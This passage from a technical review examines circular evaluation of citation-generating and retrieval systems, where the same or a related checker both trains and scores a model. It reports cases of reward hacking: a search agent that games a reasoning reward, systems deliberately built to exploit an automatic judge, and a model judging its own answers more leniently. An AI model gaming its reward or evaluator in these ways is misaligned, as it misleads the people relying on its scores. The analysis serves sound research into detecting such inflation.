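### A before-and-after comparison with a different training checker

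CaLF is the clearest case here of people comparing a trained citation model with a suitable baseline. In *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024) sampled answers from a model, kept those that a checker called AlignScore found well supported, and fine-tuned the model on them over several rounds. In training, they also used AlignScore to identify the words that mattered most for factual support. The reported scores came from a different checker, TRUE. They chose AlignScore partly because its architecture and training data differ from TRUE's.

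The baseline was the same model, MistralOrca-7B, with ordinary fine-tuning on only four examples. Four people judged 180 answers, 30 from each version on each of ASQA, ELI5 and a set of questions asking for short biographies. They assessed citation recall and precision much as ALCE's annotators had, and rated how informative, coherent and fluent each answer was.

| Questions | Citation F1, annotators | Citation F1, TRUE | Informativeness (1 to 5), annotators |
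|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 65.2 → 93.7 | 62.6 → 81.5 | 4.07 → 4.67 |
| ELI5 | 68.7 → 82.7 | 57.7 → 73.1 | 4.13 → 3.30 |
| Biographies | 84.3 → 97.3 | recall only: 69.3 → 92.7 | 4.60 → 4.87 |

On ASQA, the annotators found a gain of 28.5 points, compared with 18.9 as measured by TRUE. On ELI5, the gain was 14.0 points according to the annotators and 15.4 according to TRUE. The ratios of these gains, 151% and 91%, aren't true confirmed shares because TRUE's scores are averages from three training runs on the full benchmark, while the annotators read 30 answers per version. Still, these results don't suggest that TRUE greatly exaggerated the improvement. The larger human gain on ASQA is also what the earlier decomposition predicts for a held-out judge with constant error rates.

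The annotators were volunteers and the paper's own authors. They had detailed guidelines with examples, but the paper doesn't mention whether they knew which model had written each answer. If they did, the authors among them might have favoured their own method. That bias alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 28.5 points, though it might explain a smaller one.

On ELI5, the citations improved but the annotators found the answers much less informative, which also shows why it is important to ask about more than citations. Aly and colleagues attribute this to poor search results. When the passages contained little of use, CaLF still wrote statements that the passages supported instead of drawing on the model's existing knowledge. The high citation scores were accurate, but the statements did little to answer the question.

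ALCE's other measures did not show this loss of usefulness. On the full ELI5 benchmark, the share of expected facts rose slightly, from 17.3% to 18.4%, and the fluency score rose from 60.5 to 62.7. The contrast is only suggestive, because annotators judged just thirty answers per version and the automatic scores cover different questions. Still, it suggests that citations can really improve while the answers become less useful in a way that automatic measures miss.

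This study provides little evidence about circular evaluation because CaLF's main version used AlignScore in training. Aly and colleagues also trained a version with TRUE as the filter, but they didn't include it in the human evaluation.

### One classifier for training labels and scores

In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) used human judgments as well as a checker that influenced both training and scoring, although they didn't use preference pairs. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on AQuAMuSe, a dataset that pairs search queries with web passages and summaries from Wikipedia. The summaries had no citations, so they used an entailment model to add them by finding the passage that best supported each sentence. They later used the same model to calculate AutoAIS, the share of cited sentences that the model classified as supported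 by their citations.

Fierro and colleagues tested whether planning an answer would improve its citations. One version of their model wrote answers directly. The other two first listed questions for the answer to address. One of these wrote its own questions, and the other copied them from a set prepared for each passage. People judged the citations in 50 answers from each version.

| Version | AutoAIS | Fully supported, annotators | Partially supported, annotators |
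|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 72.6% | 46.9% | 5.2% |
| Plan with new questions | 74.2% | 49.4% | 5.6% |
| Plan with copied questions | 74.4% | 58.3% | 4.1% |

The entailment model found far more support than the annotators did. For the version without a plan, its score was 26 points higher than theirs, and it would still be about 20 points higher if partial support counted as full support. If AutoAIS was about the same on the 50 annotated answers as on the full test set, the entailment model must have passed nearly half of the sentences that lacked full support. By comparison, TRUE's false-pass rate on ALCE answers was only about 18%.

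The study can't show that circular training caused this difference, because all three versions learned from citations chosen by the same entailment model, and nobody annotated answers from a model that hadn't. The entailment model may have been just as lenient with answers written before the training. The annotators also agreed with each other only 70% of the time on this dataset, and their instructions warned that sentences would often misrepresent the evidence or add to it, which may have made them stricter.

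Planning with copied questions raised AutoAIS by only 1.7 points, but the rate of full support found by annotators rose by 11.4 points, a statistically significant increase. A circular score can therefore badly overstate how good the citations are and still understate an improvement. This can happen when a checker passes so many unsupported sentences that replacing them with supported ones barely changes its score.

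Fierro and colleagues also tested the version that writes new questions on ALCE, without any further training. Annotators judged its answers to 50 questions from ASQA and 50 from ELI5, along with answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna that Gao and colleagues had released with their own human evaluation. They counted only sentences with citations:

| System | Fully supported on ASQA | Fully supported on ELI5 |
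|---|---|---|
| Plan with new questions | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| ChatGPT | 78.0% | 75.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 57.9% | 37.6% |

The trained model's lead over ChatGPT was 10.6 points on ASQA and 11.7 on ELI5. Its lead in ALCE's citation F1, as calculated by TRUE, was about 5 and 10 points. These measures aren't directly comparable, because ALCE gives uncited sentences a recall of zero. For example, 37.6% of Vicuna's cited sentences on ELI5 had full support, but Gao and colleagues' annotators had found full support for only 13.4% of all its sentences. Vicuna probably left many sentences uncited, which would help explain why TRUE's scores for it matched human judgments so closely earlier.

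Human annotators confirmed that the trained model cited more accurately than ChatGPT on these questions, and agreement between annotators was around 90%. However, the model's answers contained less of the expected content than ChatGPT's. On ELI5 they covered 5.2% of the expected facts, compared with 12.0% for ChatGPT, and on ASQA they included 33.8% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4%.

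## What happens when a different judge scores the answers

Human annotation is slow, and CaLF's annotators read only 30 answers per version on each dataset. A second automatic judge can score a whole benchmark, which makes it the most practical check on a circular result. But it also makes errors, and some of them may be the same errors the training checker makes.

### Rescoring a citation refiner

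Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*. They trained a refiner, a model that corrects the citations in a finished answer without changing its text. The training data came from WebGLM-QA, a dataset of answers written by GPT-3 with citations to web sources. Those citations were too poor to learn from, so the researchers removed them, tried every combination of sources for each statement, and used an entailment model to find the combinations that supported it. They then trained Mistral-7B to name the sources a statement should cite.

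TRUE produced the main scores. When Llama-2-7B wrote the answers from a prompt with two examples, the refiner raised citation F1 on WebGLM-QA from 36.8% to 60.0%. For Llama-3-8B, which already cited well, F1 rose from 72.9% to 74.9%. Among six models fine-tuned on the dataset, precision rose by 6 to 9 points while recall fell by 1 to 5, so the refiner probably helped these models mostly by deleting citations.

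The entailment model TRUE had both chosen the training citations and scored the result, so Qian and colleagues checked whether the gain was genuine. They rescored answers from the two Llama models with GPT-3.5-turbo, which answered yes or no to whether the cited sources supported a statement. The two judges applied clearly different standards, but answers that TRUE rated higher also tended to score higher with GPT-3.5-turbo. Qian and colleagues concluded that the improvement was genuine.

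The result makes it unlikely that the whole gain came from TRUE's peculiarities. It can't show how large the real gain is, because two judges can produce the same ranking with very different gaps between scores, as in the TREC comparison.

Qian and colleagues' main results contain a similar case. They report every score under ALCE's rules and under their own looser rules, which allow some uncited sentences and more supplementary citations. Refinement improved scores under both sets of rules for every model on every dataset, but the two gains for Llama-3-8B on ASQA differed widely. With the same answers and the same checker, F1 rose by 0.7 points under ALCE's rules and by 9.3 under the looser ones.

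A correlation across models is even weaker evidence. Before refinement, Llama-2-7B had a citation recall of 28% and Llama-3-8B had 73%. Any competent judge would detect a 45-point difference, so two judges' scores could correlate strongly even if they disagreed about how refinement affected Llama-3-8B.

### Gains on a scorer that took no part in training

In three systems from earlier sections, one model or signal selects the training examples and a different model produces the reported score:

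| System | Training signal | Scorer | Citation F1, baseline → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO, Li and colleagues | Labels from the Self-RAG model | TRUE | ASQA: 63.5 → 71.2. StrategyQA: 30.4 → 39.6. ELI5: 18.2 → 25.2 |
| CaLF, Aly and colleagues, on Llama-2-7B | AlignScore | TRUE | ASQA: 55.0 → 70.4. ELI5: 48.7 → 66.5 |
| CaLF on Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlignScore | TRUE | ASQA: 66.7 → 76.2. ELI5: 49.9 → 66.0 |
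| SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues | The answering model's own probabilities | GPT-4o | LongBench-Cite: 73.8 → 77.9 |

All of these changes are positive, and several are as large as the gains from circular systems. If the scorer's error rates stayed constant, the real improvements would be somewhat larger than the table shows.

For APO, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on about 6,300 cited answers as their baseline. To build preference pairs, they used the Self-RAG model to label which retrieved documents were relevant and which supported each statement. A generator then wrote a good version of the statement from the supporting documents and a bad version either from irrelevant documents or under an instruction to make a particular mistake, such as inventing a fact.

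The Self-RAG model therefore never compared the two versions. Its errors could affect which documents counted as support, but good and bad statements differed mostly because of how the generator wrote them. A model trained this way has fewer chances to learn the checker's quirks than one trained on whatever the checker scores highest.

The ASQA gain hardly depended on the training algorithm. The version of DPO that Li and colleagues used gave an F1 of 71.2%, and three alternatives gave between 70.5% and 70.9%. The gain depended slightly on including ASQA's own training questions in the preference data. Without them, F1 was 69.4%.

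On ELI5, fine-tuning on the good statements gave a citation F1 of 32.5%, higher than preference training. But the share of expected facts in the answers fell from 13.0% to 10.6%, so even with a held-out judge, a model can score better on citations while answering less of the question.

CaLF's gains are larger, averaging 15.5 points across three models and two datasets. Its training checker, AlignScore, has 355 million parameters, far fewer than TRUE, and was trained on 15 datasets covering summarization, retrieval and paraphrasing as well as entailment. Aly and colleagues considered a stronger checker, TrueTeacher, but rejected it for the main experiments, partly because it resembles TRUE more closely than AlignScore does.

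### Changing only the training checker

Aly and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring the effect of circularity. They trained the same model on ASQA with four different checkers and scored every version with TRUE. To keep the comparison manageable, they limited the filtered data to 32 examples and left out the step that gives extra weight to factual words. They also report each checker's AUC for detecting unsupported text in summaries, which is the chance that the checker scores a random supported summary above a random unsupported one.

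| Training checker | AUC on summaries | Citation F1, scored by TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| A DeBERTa entailment model | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Among the three checkers other than TRUE, a more accurate checker produced a better model. TRUE ranks third of the four for accuracy, but the model trained with it scored highest by more than four points. Aly and colleagues think the most likely explanation is "model biases leaking through evaluation".

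A straight line through the other three results predicts an F1 of about 74% for a checker as accurate as TRUE, and the circular version scored about 8 points higher. In the main experiments, the same model averaged 62.6% without checker-based training. Training with TRUE gained 19 points over that baseline, and about 40% of the gain would have disappeared if TRUE had performed like an equally accurate outside checker.

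This estimate is rough because it depends on a line through three data points, and the full version of CaLF varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. TRUE may also be better at judging citations than its accuracy on summaries suggests. Some of the 8 points could reflect a consistent definition of support, which Song and colleagues consider a legitimate reason to use one checker throughout. But TrueTeacher's resemblance to TRUE may have raised its score too. If so, the line is too high and the circular advantage is larger than 8 points.

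When Aly and colleagues altered a set of answers so that every sentence cited all the retrieved passages, citation recall as measured by TRUE fell from 84.1% to 75.6%. Adding passages can't remove support that is already there, so TRUE must have wrongly rejected some of the sentences. They also found that TRUE gives more weight to information near the start of its input. A model trained on TRUE's judgements could learn to cite fewer passages, or to put the most useful one first, and gain points that it wouldn't get from another checker.

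A second scorer would have made the experiment much more informative. Write $S(i,j)$ for the score that checker $j$ gives to a model trained with checker $i$, and let $T$ be TRUE and $A$ be AlignScore. The quantity of interest is

$$[S(T,T) - S(A,T)] - [S(T,A) - S(A,A)].$$

The first bracket is 81.9 − 74.0 = 7.9 points. The second needs AlignScore's scores for the same two models. If AlignScore also scored the TRUE-trained model 7.9 points higher, the result would be zero, and TRUE would be the better training checker. If AlignScore found no difference between the models, the full 7.9 points would look like an effect of circularity. The subtraction cancels any real difference in quality between the two models, provided both scorers measure it on about the same scale.

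### A reward without a checker

Of the training signals in the table, SelfCite's is the least similar to its scorer. The reward described earlier tests both whether the model needs the cited text to produce the statement and whether that text is sufficient without the other documents. In the lighthouse example, citing passage C for the closing date should score well, because the model would be much less likely to write "1968" without it, while citing the passage about goats should score badly, because removing it would not change that likelihood.

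Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a model already fine-tuned to cite. They sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised the average F1 from 73.8% to 77.5%. They then trained the model on 2,000 preference pairs made from these choices, using SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The trained model reached 77.9% without reranking and 79.1% with it.

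The average citation also grew during training, from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens (word fragments). A longer citation is more likely to contain the needed evidence, so part of the gain could come from length alone. Results on HotpotQA, one of the benchmark's five datasets, help to separate the two effects:

| Citations chosen by | F1 on HotpotQA | Average length, all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 64.1 | 83.5 |
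| Greatest length | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| SelfCite reward | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| SelfCite reward, with a lower length limit | 66.4 | 84.5 |

Always choosing the longest citation added only 1 point. Reranking added 4.7 points, and 2.3 of those remained when a lower length limit kept citations about as long as the original ones. The limit also excluded some good long citations, so at least half of the 4.7-point gain probably came from choosing better text.

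Length became a more serious problem in training. Chuang and colleagues added padding to short rejected citations. Without this padding, the model's citations grew to 152.9 tokens, precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9% to 62.9%, and F1 fell to 60.5%, below its starting point. With the padding, F1 reached 71.5%.

The reward alone would probably not have revealed this failure, because both parts of the reward tend to rise when a model cites more text. The statement usually becomes harder to predict once the cited text is removed and easier to predict from the citation alone. GPT-4o's grades revealed the problem because they also measure whether each citation is relevant.

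GPT-4o's scores also showed when training had gone too far. F1 on HotpotQA was 65.7% with 1,000 preference pairs, 71.5% with 2,000, 70.3% with 4,000 and 64.4% with 8,000, when the average citation had grown to 195 tokens. Research on reward models would predict this rise and fall, but a developer who looked only at the reward might have kept training.

The final gain of 4.1 points is modest compared with the variation in the benchmark. LongCite-8B's developers reported an average F1 of 72.0% for the model, while Chuang and colleagues measured 73.8%. The gain also calls for caution because, in the TREC evaluation, GPT-4o tended to give partial credit for a shared theme, and longer citations give it more text in which to find one.

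### Two checkers in one training run

Huang and colleagues provide a less controlled comparison. For reinforcement learning, they replaced TRUE with a smaller classifier, a version of AttrScore. They also tried selection with TRUE and reinforcement learning with AttrScore separately, starting from the same distilled model, and scored all the results with TRUE. Some versions received a reward for each sentence and citation, and others received a single reward for the whole answer.

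| Method | Checker in training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, detailed rewards | TRUE | +1.9 | +6.4 | +9.1 | +9.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, detailed rewards | AttrScore | +1.5 | +4.4 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| Selection, single reward | TRUE | +0.1 | +0.5 | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, single reward | AttrScore | +1.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +3.6 |

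With detailed rewards, the TRUE-trained model gained more on every measure, and on ELI5 recall it gained almost six times as much. One would expect this if training on TRUE inflated TRUE's scores. But with a single reward, the AttrScore-trained model gained more on three of the four measures. If training on TRUE's verdicts were enough to produce a large advantage, that advantage should appear with both kinds of reward.

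TRUE's advantage appears mainly when the selection method searches sentence by sentence and uses TRUE at every step. The training procedures also differ in ways unrelated to the checker. Selection fine-tunes the model on finished answers that outscored many alternatives. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model gradually and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point, and Huang and colleagues limited this training to save computation. To isolate the checker's effect, they would have needed to run the same algorithm with both checkers.

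Reinforcement learning after selection still helped when AttrScore provided the citation rewards and TRUE measured the gain. Both checkers are built on T5, so this is weaker evidence than a similar result from an unrelated judge.

FActScore varied little across the systems Huang and colleagues tested on ExpertQA, even when citation scores differed widely. The original LLaMA-2-7B had a citation score of 19.6% and a FActScore of 82.8%. Distillation from ChatGPT, which didn't involve TRUE, raised the citation score to 51.3% but FActScore to only 83.5%. The nearly flat FActScore in the later stages is therefore little help in judging whether circularity produced a false citation gain.

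Aly and colleagues found a clearer change when they tested CaLF on short biographies, where FActScore rose from 78.7% to 83.4%. Some remaining errors occurred because the search system returned passages about the wrong person. When both versions declined to answer if no passage title matched the person's name, they scored 86.1% and 88.9%.

### A search agent scored by its own reward model

Research agents raise a slightly different version of the same problem, because a judge may assess their intermediate reasoning as well as their final answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) worked with Search-R1, an agent that learns to use a search engine by being rewarded for correct short answers. They added a reward for reasoning that takes the retrieved documents into account.

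Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, labelled 27,000 pairs of search results and the reasoning that followed them. The researchers used 24,000 of these pairs to train a smaller reward model, built on Qwen2.5-14B, which supplied the reward. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as the reward model.

To avoid circularity, Zhou and colleagues had a different model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, assess existing search agents, and they compared the reward model with human labels. But Claude scored only agents that hadn't been trained with the new reward. The reward model itself scored the agents that had, and by its scores, the share of reasoning steps that took the documents into account rose from 60.8% to 69.7% across seven sets of questions.

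The share of correct answers also rose, from 43.1% to 44.7%. This measure compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and doesn't use a judge, so the increase is some independent evidence that training helped, though it can't confirm the nine-point gain in reasoning.

Larger gains on the reward model's score may not mean better reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues trained another version of the agent with the new reward applied from the start rather than introduced gradually, its reasoning score rose to 76.6%, but only 43.3% of its answers were correct. The researchers describe this as the agent learning to "hack" the reward. Their judging prompt may have made that easier, because the judge only has to check whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, not whether it draws the right conclusion. An agent could pass by mentioning the documents and then carrying on as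 before.

The assessment of existing agents also shows that a judge's accuracy can depend on the system it scores. On one set of questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave Search-R1 a score of 68.5% and the reward model gave it 71.2%, and they agreed on 88% of cases. For a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, the scores were 24.1% and 33.9%, and agreement fell to 73%. That version often started a new search without discussing the documents it had just found. The reward model had learned from the ordinary version's behaviour and was more lenient towards this unfamiliar behaviour.

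### How independent a second judge is

A different judge can still make the same errors as the first, so it matters how closely the two models are related, as in the research on preference leakage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, come from the same developer. Zhou and colleagues found that the two agreed closely and took this as support for their training labels. But that agreement also makes Claude 4.5 Sonnet less useful as an independent check on a model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels.

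A judge may also be related to the model that wrote the answers, and language models tend to rate their own text, or text like it, too highly, which is called self-preference. If a judge overrates the baseline and the trained model equally, most of the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, unless training makes the answers more like the judge's own writing. Many citation systems learn from answers that ChatGPT wrote, so a GPT judge could overstate the improvement from this training even if it never selected a training example. An entailment model such as TRUE doesn't write answers, so it has no style of its own to prefer, but it can still score some kinds of wording higher than others.

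Agreement rates can reveal how many errors two judges share. Suppose both give yes-or-no verdicts, with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ against human labels, and they disagree with each other on a share $d$ of cases. They disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so the share of cases on which both are wrong is

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}.$$

A researcher on *Beyond Correctness* labelled 100 cases by hand. The reward model disagreed with these labels on 9% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed on 15%. The two models disagreed with each other on about 10% of a larger test set. If these rates apply to the same kind of cases, both models were wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 1.4% if their errors had been independent. Claude, which labelled the reward model's training data, would then share more than three-quarters of the reward model's errors.

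A high overlap is expected here because one model learned directly from the other. The exact figure is uncertain because it is based on only 100 labels, and Zhou and colleagues used a member of their own team as the annotator. But the calculation needs only a small set of labelled cases, so a developer could apply it to any proposed second judge before relying on its scores. Labels on the trained model's own answers would be most useful, because those answers may contain the errors that the training checker missed.

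## Experiments that deliberately build the judge into the system

Most of the developers described so far used a checker to improve citations, and circularity was a side effect. Other researchers have deliberately built a judge into a system, then compared its scores with human labels or another outside measure. Most of these experiments involve search results or whole question-answering systems, so their numbers don't apply directly to citation training.

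### Reranking search results with the judge's own labels

The best-known experiment uses submissions to the 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation. In its retrieval task, systems returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each question without writing an answer. The organizers graded the passages with UMBRELA, an LLM judge prompted to rate how relevant a passage is to a question. Human assessors also graded passages for 27 of the 301 questions.

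Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, simulated what would have happened if every team had used UMBRELA in its own system:

1. They took the top 60 of the 75 submissions.
2. They sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order among passages with equal grades.
3. They scored each new list twice, once with the same UMBRELA grades and once with the human grades.
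4. They compared how the two sets of scores ranked the systems.

The scores use a measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rewards a system for putting the most relevant passages first. If the passage at rank $i$ has grade $g_i$, a common version is

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible list}}.$$

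A score of 1 means that no other list of passages could do better under those grades.

Suppose someone asks why the Carrow Point lighthouse closed, and the search returns three passages in this order:

| Passage | Human grade | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| The keepers' goats | 0 | 0 |
| Silt in the harbour | 3 | 2 |
| The closure in 1968 | 1 | 3 |

This order has an NDCG of 0.66 under the human grades and 0.65 under the judge's. Sorting by the judge's grades puts the 1968 passage first and the passage about goats last. NDCG then rises to 0.80 under the human grades, which is a real improvement. Under the judge's grades it necessarily rises to 1.00, because those grades now determine both the actual order and the best possible one. A real system can still score below 1 if its search missed some passages that the judge rated highly.

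The simulation had a similar result. Reranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems' human scores. But twelve systems now had UMBRELA scores above 0.95 and human scores between 0.68 and 0.72.

The two sets of scores also disagreed more often about which systems were better. Before reranking, they put about 8% of system pairs in opposite orders, and afterwards 18%. Kendall's tau expresses the same comparison as a correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, had run the same simulation earlier and also reported results for smaller groups:

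| Systems compared | Tau before reranking | Tau after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the best systems, UMBRELA and the assessors already disagreed often before reranking, so circularity accounts for only a small part of the disagreement there.

Some of the drop for the top 60 may also have come from how similar the systems were. Passing every system through the same reranker makes them more alike, and the human scores of the twelve highest-scoring systems differed by only four points. With 27 questions, chance alone could change the order of systems that close together. Reranking with a different judge of similar quality would show how much of the drop came from using UMBRELA twice.

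#### Clarke and Dietz's argument

The track's organizers had concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors, citing a tau of 0.89 across all submissions. Clarke and Dietz objected that weak systems raise the correlation because they are easy to tell apart. Research progress depends on comparing the strongest systems, where agreement was much lower.

Their main argument is that judging relevance and ranking by relevance are the same task. Any developer can add a public judge to a system, and the system may well improve. But the judge then stops being a useful measure, because no system can score higher than one that ranks by the judge's grades. They also argue that a high correlation on existing systems can't show that a judge will work for later systems that include it.

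A team at the University of Waterloo built a judge into two submissions, with very different results. One re-sorted the track's baseline results using an LLM's grades, which moved them from 9th to 4th in the human ranking and from 7th to 3rd in the UMBRELA ranking. The other, which the team designed to exploit automatic judging, pooled results from 15 preliminary runs and ranked them with GPT-4o. It placed 5th in the UMBRELA ranking but 28th in the human one.

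ALCE's reranking test and Think&Cite are the closest parallels to citation training, because citation training is less directly circular than the UMBRELA experiment. That experiment also concerns relevance, and a relevant passage doesn't necessarily support a particular statement.

### Judges and rankers from the same model family

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether LLM judges favour rankers built on language models. They used BM25, a keyword-matching method, to find 100 passages for each of 97 questions from two earlier TREC evaluations, then reranked those passages. Several versions of Google's Gemini judged the results.

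For comparison, Balog and colleagues created "oracle" rankings by sorting the passages by human grades, and made worse versions by swapping some of the best passages with some of the worst. On the 2019 questions, the perfect oracle had an NDCG of 0.892 with human grades and 0.864 with grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro. A ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747 and 0.947, so the judge reversed the human order. They interpret this as a substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers.

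However, the oracle rankings are circular too, because the same human grades determine both their order and their scores. A second group of assessors would probably have scored them lower. Without such a group, the experiment can't separate bias towards language models from ordinary disagreement about relevance.

Two comparisons among the published scores avoid this problem because neither involves an oracle. One measures the gain from replacing BM25's order with the Gemini ranker's. The other measures the gain from using Gemini instead of FLAN-UL2, an older Google model, in the same ranking method.

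| Judge | BM25 → Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2019 | BM25 → Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2020 | FLAN-UL2 → Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2019 | FLAN-UL2 → Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | +24.1 | +21.6 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +23.5 | +21.4 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +27.2 | +24.8 | +4.7 | +2.8 |

Human assessors also found a large gain over BM25. The gain in their grades was 87% to 89% of the gain measured when the same model ranked and judged the passages, and slightly larger than the gain measured when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The small differences the LLM judges found between the two LLM rankers are much less reliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro found a statistically significant advantage for the Gemini ranker in both years, while the human grades showed no significant difference in either. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was judging its own rankings, exaggerated the advantage most.

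Gemini 1.5 Pro scored BM25 about 21 points higher than the assessors did on the 2019 questions, although BM25 doesn't use a language model. A judge can therefore score a system much higher than humans do without any circularity, so the difference between 0.95 and about 0.70 after UMBRELA reranking shouldn't all be counted as inflation caused by reranking.

Balog and colleagues found no sign that their judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred text written by a language model. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 question-passage pairs, the judge didn't rate them as more relevant. This is mildly reassuring for citation systems trained on answers from a language model, but a model judging whether a passage is relevant to a question could behave differently from one judging whether a source supports a claim.

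*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) is closer to citation checking because its judges assess whether answers are grounded in retrieved passages. It compares how a model judges its own answer with how other judges treat the same answer. The experiment tried to induce false claims in the answers. When an answer avoided the false claim, the model that wrote it flagged it 4.3 percentage points less often than the other judges.

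*Eval-Pair Matrix* argues against interpreting this as a model's leniency towards its own writing. The experiment's labels record only whether an answer adopted the induced claim, while the judges check grounding more broadly, so a flag on one of these answers may be correct.

### Filtering sentences with the judge's own citation check

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system gains from knowing parts of its evaluation. They built Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations, and scored it with AutoARGUE, an LLM judge based on Llama 3.3. AutoARGUE checks whether each citation supports its sentence and whether the report contains a set of expected facts. The test had 19 report requests, and human assessors wrote the expected facts without help from a language model.

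Crucible first writes its own list of questions that a good report should answer. It then retrieves documents, extracts a sentence and a citation for each question, and assembles the best sentences into a report. The researchers gave it increasing access to the evaluation. The changes below are relative increases over the basic version:

| Information given to Crucible | How Crucible used it | Change in AutoARGUE's scores |
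|---|---|---|
| The judge's citation prompt | Dropped sentences whose citations failed the judge's check | Citation support up 18% to 20% |
| The judge's prompt for finding facts | Also dropped sentences whose source passage lacked the intended fact | Citation support up 24% to 33% |
| The assessors' list of expected facts | Replaced its own list of questions | Share of expected facts covered up 44% to 59% |

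Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure when it had both the prompts and the expected facts. The researchers don't regard these scores as real achievements.

Crucible also outscored systems designed for other evaluations, by 16% to 100% depending on the measure. This is weaker evidence that knowing the evaluation helps, because the systems differ in many other ways.

Crucible's citation filter closely resembles the training-data filters in AGREE and PA-RAG, except that Crucible applies it while writing the test reports. Nobody scored the main set of reports by hand, but the research team compared two reports on one topic and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One member found the citations in the filtered report more faithful and had fewer doubts about its accuracy.

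Versions of Crucible submitted to TREC 2025 provide some evidence from human judgments. In the RAGTIME track, the citation filter raised the automatic support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the versions with the filter all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, versions scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that the filter exposed a weakness in AutoARGUE.

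The two tracks used different questions and documents, so these scores can't show what share of the automatic gain human scoring would confirm. The human scores cover a wider range than the automatic gain, so the filter could still have helped readers considerably. The comparison does suggest that AutoARGUE could no longer distinguish between versions once they had all passed its check, although people could still find large differences between them.

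A fairer comparison may be possible within RAGTIME. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors checked citations in the short reports, while AutoARGUE scored both short and long ones. Comparing the two sets of scores for the short reports would show how much of the filter's gain people confirmed. However, an error in assigning the work left nearly a third of the human labels missing, and the organizers filled them in with GPT-5 Mini.

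*Insider Knowledge* tests whether a judge can be exploited, but offers no way to detect whether a particular system has done so. In its test, a researcher adds the judge's own filter to an existing system, then scores the result with both the judge and people. If only the judge's score rises, the judge is vulnerable to this kind of optimization, but if both scores rise, the filter is a useful addition to the system. The same test would work for a citation checker.

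Dietz and colleagues also recommend keeping prompts and expected facts secret and running evaluations on platforms where developers can't see them. These measures wouldn't protect a benchmark such as ALCE, whose checker is already public.

### Revising answers on a judge's feedback

A judge can also affect answers by telling a model what to fix. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, tested what happens when the judge hasn't seen the material that an answer should follow. A language model wrote answers, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed their faults, and the model revised the answers.

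The researchers did not use an LLM judge to score the revisions because they reasoned that if it made errors similar to the feedback judge's, those errors would look like improvement. They used programs to check the revisions on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. For HaluEval, a set of factual questions, they compared each answer with the known correct answer by matching text or using an entailment model.

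| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the source material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with the source material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| An accurate report of what had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, feedback from the uninformed judge made the model's answers worse. The model fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that it had met. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell after each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. But this judge hadn't seen the instructions, which would be unusual in practice.

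HaluEval is closer to citation checking because the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. Answers lost 3.7 points with the judge's feedback and 3.0 points when the model was only told to revise, so the feedback made no clear difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the feedback instead, answers lost 7.3 points without the supporting text and gained 15.7 points with it.

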